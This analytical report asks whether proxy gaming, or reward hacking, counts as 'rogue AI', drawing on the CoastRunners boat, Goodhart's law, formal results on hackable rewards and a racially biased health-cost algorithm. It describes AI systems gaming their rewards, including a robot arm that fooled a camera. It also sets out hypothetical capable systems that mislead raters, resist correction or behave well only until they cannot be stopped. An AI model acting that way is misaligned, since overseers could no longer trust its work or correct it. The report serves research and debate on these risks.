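# Whether present-day proxy gaming belongs in a category of rogue AI

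## What proxy gaming is and how it came to be listed under rogue AI

Proxy gaming happens when an AI system scores well on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal, but fails at the goal itself. Some researchers call this specification gaming, since the system satisfies the literal statement of its objective, and many call it reward hacking when the proxy is a reward signal. Writers use the looser term "rogue AI" for anything from a system that works against people's interests to one that has escaped human control and could do catastrophic harm. In 2023, a widely read survey of catastrophic AI risks listed proxy gaming first among the routes to rogue AI, and one of its examples of proxy gaming was a boat in a video game.

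The boat comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who were then at the company. OpenAI was training programs to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward getting round the course. Clark and Amodei write that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

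The program learned the game by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. As the program acts, it receives numbers called the reward. The training procedure adjusts the program's policy (the rule that turns what it observes into its next action) to make behaviour that brought more reward more likely. Only the reward guides this adjustment. The reward here was the game's score, so crossing the finishing line mattered only to the extent that it coincided with earning points.

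Training produced a policy that, instead of racing, steered the boat into an isolated lagoon and turned it in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. Although the boat kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, its score was on average 20 percent above that of human players, and higher than a boat could earn by completing the course normally. The policy excelled at collecting points, which were the proxy, but was useless for the actual goal of finishing the race.

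Clark and Amodei blamed the designers for misspecifying the reward, and suggested three remedies. A program could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would go round the course. People could rate some of its runs, and they thought a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the boat from going in circles. Or a program could train on many racing games and carry over a common-sense idea of what racing is, though they warned that this extrapolation might also go wrong. In the post, which does not use the word "rogue", they called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game, but warned that imperfect proxies elsewhere sometimes lead to "undesired or even dangerous actions".

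### Goodhart's law

People knew about this kind of failure long before they saw it in trained programs. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

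That wording is too strong, because plenty of measures survive being targets. Recent formal work asks when they do. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from about the simplest model possible:

M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure that somebody maximises, G is the true goal, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. Optimising the measure amounts to keeping the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and raising m. What happens to G among the cases that remain?

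An extreme value of the measure M can come from an extreme value of the goal G or from an extreme error, and the relationship between M and G among the top scorers depends on which is more common. If the errors follow a normal distribution, huge ones are extremely rare, and the correlation falls to zero so slowly that the measure stays usable in practice for a long time. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge errors dominate the top of the ranking and the correlation there turns negative.

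*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that goal and error are independent. Instead of only correlation, it also examines E[G | M > m], the expected value of the goal when the proxy measure exceeds a threshold m. As m rises, this value climbs to its maximum in the best case and falls to its minimum in the strong case. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies these results to general-purpose AI, arguing that optimising a proxy is useful while the goal has a heavier tail than the error, becomes useless as the error's tail thickens, and does harm beyond that. Goodhart's law by itself therefore does not predict disaster from every imperfect objective, because the prediction depends on how large the proxy's errors can get, and nobody knows that for most real objectives.

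The model also leaves out how a proxy diverges from its goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following a paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional case, the proxy and goal correlate imperfectly, so anyone who selects for the extreme of the proxy should expect some disappointment, like a basketball coach who drafts players on height alone. In the extremal case, optimisation pushes into a region where the old correlation no longer holds. In the causal case, changing the proxy doesn't change the goal, and in the adversarial case, someone with other aims exploits the proxy.

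CoastRunners looks like the extremal case. For a player who goes round the course, points and progress rise together, because the targets lie along the route. The boat circled instead, which ordinary players do not do, so the pattern in their play was no evidence about the boat's. This mechanism is also hard to anticipate, because a proxy may show no sign of trouble under weak optimisation, and a stronger optimiser can then produce very different behaviour. If a weaker training run had never found the lagoon, OpenAI might have kept its assumption.

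### The category in the 2023 survey

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, set out to organise scattered arguments about AI catastrophe for a wide audience. They sorted the risks into four classes, each with its own type of cause:

- malicious use, where people employ AI to do harm on purpose (an intentional cause);
- the AI race, where competition pushes companies and states to deploy unsafe systems (an environmental or structural cause);
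- organisational risks, where accidents happen inside the bodies that build and run AI (an accidental cause);
- rogue AIs, where the difficulty lies in controlling the technology itself (an internal cause).

Hendrycks and colleagues define rogue AIs as "systems that pursue goals against our interests". They treat this risk as unique to AI, unlike malicious use, races and accidents, which are risks of many dangerous technologies. If such a system were more intelligent than people and they could not steer it, they would lose control of it, meaning that they could no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. The chapter then describes four mechanisms that might lead to this, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider more speculative than the material in their earlier chapters. The first is proxy gaming. The second is goal drift, in which a system's goals change over time, for instance because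 something useful as a means becomes an end. The third is power-seeking, in which a system acquires resources or influence to serve some other goal. The fourth is deception, in which a system appears to be under control when it is not.

The chapter's examples of proxy gaming begin with people. Pupils learn to pass standardised tests without learning the material. In 1902 French officials in Hanoi paid a reward for every rat tail, and residents cut off the tails and let the rats go. Another version of the chapter, which circulated as an online post, instead has a well-known story about Soviet nail factories that made uselessly small nails when the authorities counted them and uselessly large ones when the authorities weighed them. The three AI examples are recommender systems that select content to keep people on a platform, a healthcare algorithm that used past spending to estimate medical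 need, and the CoastRunners boat.

The human examples fit this chapter a little awkwardly. Hendrycks and colleagues have just introduced rogue AI as a risk that other technologies do not pose, but the first mechanism they describe also arose in schools and colonial offices with little or no technology. Any risk peculiar to AI must therefore come from something added to the gaming, such as greater capability or power to act in the world. Hendrycks and colleagues point to both, arguing that more intelligent agents will be better at finding loopholes and that systems with more power will have more means of exploiting them.

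Hendrycks and colleagues are also careful not to claim too much. In their summary, they call proxy gaming "one possible mechanism that could result in an uncontrolled AI". They go further when discussing power-seeking, conceding that an agent with an unintended goal "would not necessarily be a problem" so long as people had enough power to prevent its harmful actions. Taken at their word, they treat the boat's behaviour as an early case of something that might one day help to produce a rogue AI, not as an example of one. A hurried reader could easily miss this, since the boat appears under the heading "Rogue AIs", about a page after a definition broad enough that one might try to apply it to the boat.

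The scheme's categories also overlap. Under deception, the survey describes a robot arm that researchers were training to grasp a ball. They used a camera to judge its success, and the arm learned to put its hand between the lens and the ball so that it seemed to be holding the ball. This is also proxy gaming by the survey's own definition, because the arm scored well on what the camera recorded without picking up the ball.

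The Center for AI Safety, where the three authors worked, also published a short web version of the survey. Its passage on proxy gaming keeps the examples of the recommenders and the boat but leaves out the healthcare algorithm and the hedge about "one possible mechanism". Its section on organisational risks includes a warning that simple bugs in a reward function can make an AI system misbehave, with a case in which OpenAI researchers accidentally modified a language model to produce the worst output possible. The web version therefore puts two faulty rewards from OpenAI in different classes of catastrophic risk, treating the language model's as an accident and the boat's as a step towards rogue AI. It doesn't explain the difference, which may be defensible because a coding slip is easier to fix than a goal nobody can state exactly.

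Hendrycks kept this grouping in his 2024 textbook, where the chapter *Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* repeats the definition, the mechanisms, the boat example and the hedge. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some participants three articles on severe risks from AI, one of them drawn from the Center's web page. The views of the 97 readers whose answers counted shifted substantially, more than those of people who read neutral explainers. The experiment cannot show how much of that shift was due to this one text, let alone to its lines on proxy gaming.

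Later papers have not all followed the 2023 survey's influential placement of proxy gaming under rogue AI. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), a study that tests language models on moral dilemmas, lists it as a risky behaviour alongside deception, power-seeking and self-preservation, which is close to the survey's arrangement. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) puts specification gaming under goal-directedness, in a chapter on agency that is separate from autonomy, and traces the behaviour to how the task was specified. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a review that cites the survey, has no separate entry for proxy gaming; its main concepts are instrumental goals, goal misalignment, deception and situational awareness. The same review finds no established consensus on how to categorise catastrophic risks from autonomous AI.

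### A narrower definition, and where the boat falls

A few weeks before the survey appeared, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published a much stricter definition in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (Bengio, 2023). He calls an AI system "potentially rogue" if it is autonomous and could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". He defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals, which may be subgoals of something a human has asked for, and tries to achieve them.

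The survey defines rogue AI by what a system pursues, regardless of how much damage the system could do. Bengio's definition concerns what a system could do, so a machine might count as potentially rogue before it had harmed anyone. This report calls the survey's version rogue AI in the broad sense. In the strict sense, a rogue AI is an autonomous system that acts outside human control and could do catastrophic harm. The strict sense adapts Bengio's definition from potentially rogue systems to those that have actually escaped human control.

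The boat fits the broad sense poorly because of the phrase "against our interests". The policy did pursue something, if a learned rule that reliably brings about a high score can be said to pursue anything. But although OpenAI wanted a racing program and got a useless one, failing to serve an interest is different from working against it. If every failure counted, every broken program would be rogue. The boat also fits poorly because Hendrycks and colleagues assign rogue AI to internal causes, while Clark and Amodei traced the boat's behaviour to an external one, a reward that people had chosen badly. A recommender that harms its users would be a better candidate for acting against our interests, whatever one decides about its cause.

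These worries hardly matter under Bengio's definition, which rules the boat out because it had no potential for catastrophe. Whether the boat was autonomous is arguable. Bengio notes that autonomy can arise from rewards that humans set, because a system that has to work out how to obtain a reward is in effect forming its own subgoals, and a generous reader could describe the trip to the lagoon that way. But the policy could only steer a boat in a game, and neither making it better at the game nor giving it a worse reward would have endangered anyone. Bengio wrote in 2023 that highly dangerous systems of the kind he had in mind did not yet exist.

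Bengio gave proxy gaming a large part in his account of how rogue AIs might come about. His post compares AI systems with corporations. Society wants useful goods and services from corporations but gives them the more measurable goal of making a profit within the law. They then pollute where the fine costs less than compliance, or lobby to change the law. The post also describes wireheading, in which a system gets hold of its own reward. Bengio worries that keeping the reward coming may then override every other instruction. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes badly specified goals and reward tampering as ways in which people might lose control, and says such scenarios could lead to rogue AIs. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) still names the loss of control to rogue AIs as one of three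 new categories of catastrophic risk. In his usage, proxy gaming comes before rogue AI and is not an example of it.

### Instance and evidence

Whether proxy gaming is an instance of rogue AI is a separate question from whether it is evidence that rogue AI may come. The first depends on the definition of rogue AI and on the facts about a particular system. The boat is not an instance in the strict sense and is at best a doubtful one in the broad sense. No definition can settle the second question, so proxy gaming could still be evidence of a future risk even if it is not itself rogue AI.

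Someone can answer yes to either question and no to the other. They might accept the broad definition and call a harmful recommender rogue, but think this tells us nothing about superintelligent machines. Bengio's position is nearly the reverse.

An observation supports a hypothesis when it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The boat's behavior is almost as probable if no later AI system goes rogue in the strict sense as if one does, so it is very weak evidence that one will. A carelessly chosen reward would have sent the boat into the lagoon even if every later system stayed safely under control, just as the residents of Hanoi would still have cut the tails off their rats.

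The boat example works better as evidence for part of the argument. A faulty objective leads to catastrophe only if designers misstate what they want, training finds the mistake, the resulting system can do great harm, and people cannot stop it. The boat shows that competent designers can misjudge even a simple objective, and that ordinary training can find the mistake without anyone intending it to. It provides no evidence about power or resistance to correction, and nothing in Clark and Amodei's account suggests that OpenAI had any difficulty switching the system off. Evidence on those points has to come from more capable systems and from how proxy gaming changes as capability grows.

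## The case for including it: one mechanism at every level of capability

The case for filing the boat under rogue AI rests on a claim about mechanism. Whatever sent the boat into the lagoon could also cause a catastrophe, if it operated in a system with far more capability and power. Hendrycks and colleagues make most of the steps of this continuity argument in their pages on proxy gaming, without numbering them. Numbered, they run as follows:

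1. Designers can give a system only a proxy for what they want, because nobody can state or measure the whole of it.
2. Optimising a proxy tends to lead to behaviour where the proxy and the goal part.
3. A stronger optimiser finds more of this behaviour.
4. The more power a system has to act in the world, the more people lose when the proxy and the goal part.

If all four premises hold, the damage from proxy gaming grows with capability, and the argument sets no upper limit on it. The boat is then at the harmless end of a scale with catastrophe at the other end. This is a conclusion about risk, and a conclusion about classification needs a further premise, that the harmless and catastrophic results of one mechanism belong in the same category. Someone could accept the other four premises and still reject this one.

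### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a system could behave in five ways. The numbers are pure invention.

| Behaviour | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 7 | 7 |
| D | 9 | 2 |
| E | 12 | 0 |

A weak search that reaches only A, B and C picks C, which has the highest score of the three and a true value of 7. A stronger search that reaches all five behaviours picks E, which has a true value of 0. The stronger search also reaches C, but it ranks behaviours by score alone.

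A designer who tested only the weak search would have found nothing wrong with the proxy, because score and true value are identical for A, B and C. Across all five behaviours, the correlation between score and true value is about −0.7. A search that reached D would obtain a true value of 2, so widening the search helps up to C and hurts after that.

The example illustrates the argument but can't prove it, because the result depends on numbers that let only the stronger search reach the bad behaviours. If D were (9, 9) and E were (12, 12), the stronger search would be better. E is also useless rather than catastrophic. A catastrophe would need a hugely negative true value, and whether any behaviour has one depends on what the system has the power to do.

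### Why designers have only proxies

The first premise is the least controversial. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, support it with economists' work on contracts. A complete contingent contract, which specifies the right action for every contingency, would align an employee's incentives perfectly with the employer's aims. Real contracts usually have gaps, and so do the objectives that people write for AI systems.

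*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that an employee arrives with interests of their own, whereas an AI system has only the objective that people programmed into it. An incomplete objective can therefore create a conflict where none existed before, and the boat is a good example of this.

Contracts with gaps mostly still work because law and custom fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI systems that can fill gaps in a similar way. If that succeeded, designers would still write down proxies, but that would matter much less.

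### When a proxy is hackable

Is every imperfect proxy open to gaming? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this into a mathematical question. They write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

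J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The policy π′ has a higher true reward than π but a lower proxy reward. C and D in the invented example are such a pair, because moving from C to D raises the proxy score from 7 to 9 and lowers the true value from 7 to 2. The same proxy is unhackable if the only policies considered are A, B and C.

Some incomplete proxies are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because a higher score never goes with a worse result for the owner. A small change in the owner's values can make an unhackable proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen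 are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that rewards all three equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning only the kitchen (worth 3).

This robot either cleans a room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. Reinforcement learning often uses policies that choose actions with certain probabilities, and unhackability is much harder to achieve there. Suppose a set of policies contains a region where you can change those probabilities slightly in any direction and stay within the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, either they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. So any proxy that is informative, but doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does, is hackable.

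A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so two reward functions are like two tilted planes above the same patch of ground. Unless the planes slope in exactly the same direction, there is always a step that goes up on one and down on the other. Such a step corresponds to a change in policy that raises the proxy reward and lowers the intended one. This holds even among policies with nearly the highest proxy reward, because that set also has volume and so leaves room for such a change.

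For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that an unhackable proxy exists which is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the frequencies with which the policies take their actions must not all lie on one straight line. If they do, a reward function can only rank the policies along the line, reverse that ranking or make them all equal, which leaves no room for such a proxy. Even when the condition holds, the theorem does not guarantee that a designer will choose the unhackable proxy.

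This result gives the continuity argument only limited support. It shows that, for broad sets of policies, an imperfect proxy and its goal must conflict somewhere, but the conflict might be tiny, or training might never reach it. The definition of hackability also includes cases that would worry nobody, such as a robot that could solve climate change but would get a low proxy reward for doing so instead of learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their proofs also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions.

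*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) gives a looser definition. A proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable only if the policy with the highest proxy reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. A proxy could therefore rank many policies wrongly and still not count as hackable.

### What happens to the things a proxy omits

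*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a stronger conclusion from stronger assumptions. In its model, people value L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, but resources are limited. The robot's proxy objective covers only J of the L attributes, because designers leave some out by mistake, because they are hard to measure, or because including them costs too much. The robot changes the world bit by bit, and its proxy score eventually approaches the highest possible.

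If this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it and putting the freed resources into an attribute the proxy covers, so the process would not have settled down.

Losing the attributes that a proxy leaves out may be harmless if people care little about them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add conditions under which optimisation will eventually push people's utility below any given level. One condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute brings less benefit or requires giving up more of the others. The other condition is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough to cause such a loss.

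The paper's example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but puts only the first two into the proxy. In the paper's calculation, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. It eventually drops whichever two attributes the designer picks for the proxy.

The model is most useful for showing how a system's power affects the harm it can do. How much people lose depends on how far the attributes missing from the proxy can fall. In CoastRunners, the policy couldn't affect anything people needed, so the worst result was a useless boat. A system that controlled a hospital's supplies could do much more harm with an objective no worse than the boat's. However, the theorem makes the strong assumptions that the robot's only connection to people's wishes is its proxy, and that it keeps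 optimising for as long as it takes while nobody intervenes.

### Stronger optimisers and wider powers

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, gives a reason to expect more capable systems to game their proxies more. Its proxy compression hypothesis treats a reward score as a compressed version of a rich goal, so very different behaviours can get the same score. For example, a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score. If the hypothesis is right, training pushes a model towards whichever behaviour earns the score most easily, and a more capable model has more such behaviours open to it.

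*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad family of optimisation methods, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction only once as optimisation of a proxy gets stronger. The true reward may rise to a peak and then fall, as in the invented example, but it may also never fall.

The initial rates of acceptance and cheating don't determine whether correctness will keep rising. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulates a simple learning problem in which a fallible checker accepts or rejects answers. The simulated conditions start with the same acceptance rate and the same share of cheating, but differ in which answers the checker rejects. In one condition, correctness rises briefly and then declines while acceptance keeps rising. In another, both rise throughout the simulation.

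A search that finds more behaviours won't necessarily pick the worst one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and goal that a system could reach from the gap that optimisation actually produces. If a sixth behaviour with a score of 10 and a true value of −20 were added to the five, it would have by far the largest gap, but the stronger search would still pick E, which has a higher score. In work on Goodhart's law, the harm also depends on how large a proxy's errors can get. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* finds that when both the goal and the error have thin tails, dependence between them does not change the kind of effect.

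Stronger optimisers tend to find more gaps, but there are exceptions, which depend on details that designers seldom know. This is worrying because the true reward can start to fall without warning. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

Wider powers may increase the gaming itself as well as the damage from it. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an agent whose effort depends partly on what evaluators measure and partly on what people want. Such an agent will put too little effort into whatever nobody measures. Each tool it is given adds at least one quality to check, such as whether the agent used the tool correctly, and each pair of tools that interact adds another, such as whether the agent used them in a sensible order. If every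 pair interacts, T tools add at least T + T(T−1)/2 qualities, which makes 55 for ten tools and 5,050 for a hundred. If developers can check only five qualities per tool, they would cover 91 percent of the qualities with ten tools but only 10 percent with a hundred.

Wang and Huang conclude that gaming gets worse without limit as the number of tools grows. That seems too strong, since they count a trivial interaction between two tools the same as a vital one. But their basic point is sound if checking grows more slowly than the number of things that can go wrong.

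Wang and Huang also conjecture that the scale from harmless to catastrophic gaming has a capability threshold. Below it, an agent does best by putting all its effort into the task, skewed towards what evaluators measure, and people still gain from a more capable agent despite the gaming. Above it, the agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate, and extra capability may leave people worse off. They acknowledge that they have not proved this.

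The gains below the threshold seem to conflict with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result, in which optimisation eventually leaves people worse off. The difference is that Wang and Huang's agent gives some weight to what people really want, while the robot in the other model gives it none. The danger of a proxy may therefore depend on whether training instils anything besides the proxy. If the conjecture is right, it supports only part of the continuity argument. The agent's objective never changes, so one mechanism operates throughout, but gaming an evaluation and undermining it would differ in more than degree.

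### Arguing from systems that already exist

Philosophers have also argued for continuity directly from cases. In one version of the argument, the boat and ChatGPT as it was in early 2023 both count as misaligned. At that time, ChatGPT often stated falsehoods with confidence, and users could coax it into racist remarks. The argument relies on a minimal notion of a goal, under which a system has whatever goals help people predict its behaviour.

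On this view, neither system failed because it lacked ability. Going round the course is easier than finding the best circle in the lagoon, so a weaker learner might have missed the circle and raced instead. Language models often did better when users merely reworded a request, which suggests that they already had the relevant ability.

According to this argument, the two examples offer several lessons. Misalignment is hard to predict, sometimes hard to detect, and hard to remedy. Training on human ratings, for instance, reduced ChatGPT's falsehoods but did not end them. Misalignment doesn't depend on one architecture or training method, since it appeared both in a game-playing agent trained by reward and in language models trained first to predict text. It also makes systems less useful. Some misalignment arises by default in machine learning, and developers remove it, if they can, by long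 trial and error.

Each of these lessons suggests a greater risk from more capable systems. People will find it harder to detect faults in work they couldn't do themselves, such as original science. A more capable system will be better at exploiting its reward, perhaps by misleading the people who rate it. A system that pursues a goal also has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change that goal, so a single error might be permanent, which would make trial and error a poor remedy. A system that understood its own situation could behave well until people could no longer stop it. However, developers have less reason to deploy a misaligned system, especially a dangerous one, and a more capable model may learn more reliably from people's feedback.

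The boat and ChatGPT have less in common than this list suggests. Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't racing, and Clark and Amodei thought that a little human feedback might have fixed it. So the boat is good evidence that misalignment is hard to predict, but not that it is hard to detect or remedy. With ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI knew from earlier models roughly what would go wrong and still couldn't prevent it. These cases also became famous because something went wrong, so it is risky to infer from them that misalignment is the default.

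More importantly, the most serious steps in the argument rest on general reasoning about what a capable agent would have reason to do, not on either case. As described, neither the boat nor ChatGPT resisted correction or behaved well only while people were watching. Testing for these dangers therefore requires experiments on more capable systems.

### Whether the incentive to fix useless systems breaks the chain

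A racing boat that doesn't race is useless, and companies have strong reasons to fix or scrap products that don't work. They may therefore eliminate this kind of proxy gaming before it appears in a system with real power.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show two possible repairs in their model. If the robot leaves untouched everything that its proxy omits, each gain in score is a real gain for people. Alternatively, people can revise the proxy at regular intervals to cover the attributes that matter most to them at the time. Utility then rises until those attributes no longer matter more than the rest. Revision works only if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't obstruct the revisions. If the robot might waste resources, the only safe course in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

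Commercial pressure gives developers a motive to make such revisions, but it doesn't help them find out what has gone wrong. The motive is also weaker for faults that appear years later or harm somebody other than the customer, because a company loses much less money over these than over faults its customers notice. A recommender that makes money by wearing down its users is still useful to its owner. ChatGPT's falsehoods hurt OpenAI by limiting what people could use it for, but OpenAI released it anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues expect more such releases, because competition makes imperfectly controlled systems attractive to deploy if they are capable enough.

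Repairs can also shift the problem elsewhere. Wang and Huang describe a pattern in which developers patch a reward and the system starts gaming some quality that nobody was watching. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* is more hopeful, and proves that the proxies its method produces cannot be hacked in the looser sense. But methods of this kind depend on people remaining able to correct the system, and people would have lost that ability if the system went rogue in the strict sense.

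So the pressure to fix useless systems weakens the chain but doesn't break it, and it also changes which failures get through. Developers will weed out systems that fail as obviously as the boat did, and will give more power to systems whose faults are hard to see or easy to tolerate. If so, the boat is unrepresentative of the failures that matter most, which makes it weaker evidence even if the continuity argument is right.

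### From a shared mechanism to a shared category

If the argument is right, and the mechanism behind the boat's behavior could also cause a catastrophe, that is a good reason to study the boat. But it is a reason to include the boat in the category only if the category is defined by mechanism.

Some categories do group events by mechanism, regardless of severity. Seismologists count both a tremor too faint to feel and one that flattens a city as earthquakes, because both can come from a slipping fault. But a lit candle doesn't count as a house fire, even though both involve the same chemical reaction, because the term "house fire" is for burning that has got out of control.

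"Rogue AI" seems to be a term like "house fire", which applies regardless of the cause, because neither its broad definition nor its strict one specifies how a system came to behave as it does. Anyone who defends the grouping on the basis of a shared mechanism therefore needs a new definition.

A category based on mechanism is useful in practice because it directs researchers to causes early, while experiments are cheap and nobody is in danger. By the time a system could meet Bengio's definition, studying it might be hazardous. Hendrycks and colleagues had a similar concern. They set out to describe how small examples of each risk might escalate, and warned that waiting for more advanced systems before acting might be too late. They also sorted risks by source, so a harmless example of a source fits in their survey.

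This is a strong argument for studying proxy gaming early, but researchers can do that without calling it rogue AI. Skalse and colleagues open their paper with the boat example and define hackability without using the idea of rogue AI. A category based only on this mechanism would also include the gaming of Hanoi's rat-tail bounty, unless it were limited to machines, and would exclude a system that went rogue through goal drift.

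It might even misdirect research, because researchers who think rogue AI is essentially a problem of bad objectives could neglect the limits on access and the means of correction that kept the boat harmless.

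## The case for leaving it out: a wrong objective does not make an autonomous agent

Someone can accept that the boat and a future catastrophe might share a mechanism and still object to calling the boat rogue AI. They would argue that going rogue requires autonomy, which means forming and pursuing goals or subgoals without step-by-step human direction. Proxy gaming needs only an optimiser and a bad measure, and many optimisers have no autonomy, so a system can game a proxy without going rogue.

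The argument is valid, but it doesn't settle whether gaming a proxy can help make a system rogue, or whether some systems both game a proxy and are rogue. It also works only with the strict sense of rogue AI, because the broad definition in the 2023 survey doesn't include autonomy. That definition does include pursuing goals, though, so its critics can ask whether a system that games a proxy has to be pursuing anything.

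### The health-cost algorithm

One of the survey's examples suggests that a wrong objective does not make a system an autonomous agent. American hospitals and insurers use commercial software to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest.

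The researchers worked with a large academic hospital and could see the algorithm's inputs, its outputs and the quantity it predicted, which outsiders rarely can. Their main sample was 6,079 primary care patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

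Race was not an input, yet Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

The cause was the label, the quantity that the developers trained the algorithm to predict. They wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and they used total medical spending as a proxy. This was reasonable, since the programmes exist partly to save money and sicker people generally cost more. The algorithm also predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801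 a year less than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including discrimination, distrust of the health system, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a doctor even with insurance.

To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the patients whom the hospital automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A working algorithm would probably achieve less, because the simulation uses patients' actual health in the year that the algorithm has to predict. When the researchers trained a new predictor on chronic conditions, Black patients made up 26.7 percent of its highest-risk group, compared with 14.1 percent for a predictor trained in the same way on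 total costs.

This is proxy gaming by the survey's definition, because the algorithm predicted costs well but measured need badly. But the algorithm did not search for a loophole. Training compared its predictions with past bills, which no prediction could change. The gap between spending and need existed before anyone wrote the software, and the algorithm reproduced it. Obermeyer and colleagues write that accurate prediction of costs "necessarily means being racially biased on health".

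The case also fits badly with the continuity argument's premise that stronger optimisers game a proxy more. The strongest possible version of this algorithm would predict every patient's costs perfectly. Its bias would then match the bias in spending, and more computing power could not increase it. The harm could still grow, but only if more hospitals relied on the score or gave it more weight.

People also kept control of the algorithm. Doctors could weigh the score against what they knew of a patient, although they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

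When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Together they tried replacing the cost label with an index that combined costs and health. On the manufacturer's data, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score fell 84 percent, from 48,772 to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study that uses the case to test a method for choosing better labels, also treats the fault as distorted labels.

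A defender of the survey might answer that this isn't really gaming, because gaming implies finding and exploiting a weakness. That would keep the link between proxy gaming and goal pursuit, but the survey would have to give up its definition and one of its three AI examples. If the definition stands, proxy gaming includes systems that don't pursue anything in any ordinary sense, and the objection holds for those systems.

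### Whether the boat has a goal

The boat is a harder case. Its policy took actions, though only inside a game, and training did lead it to exploit a loophole. Whether the policy was pursuing a goal depends on what counts as having a goal.

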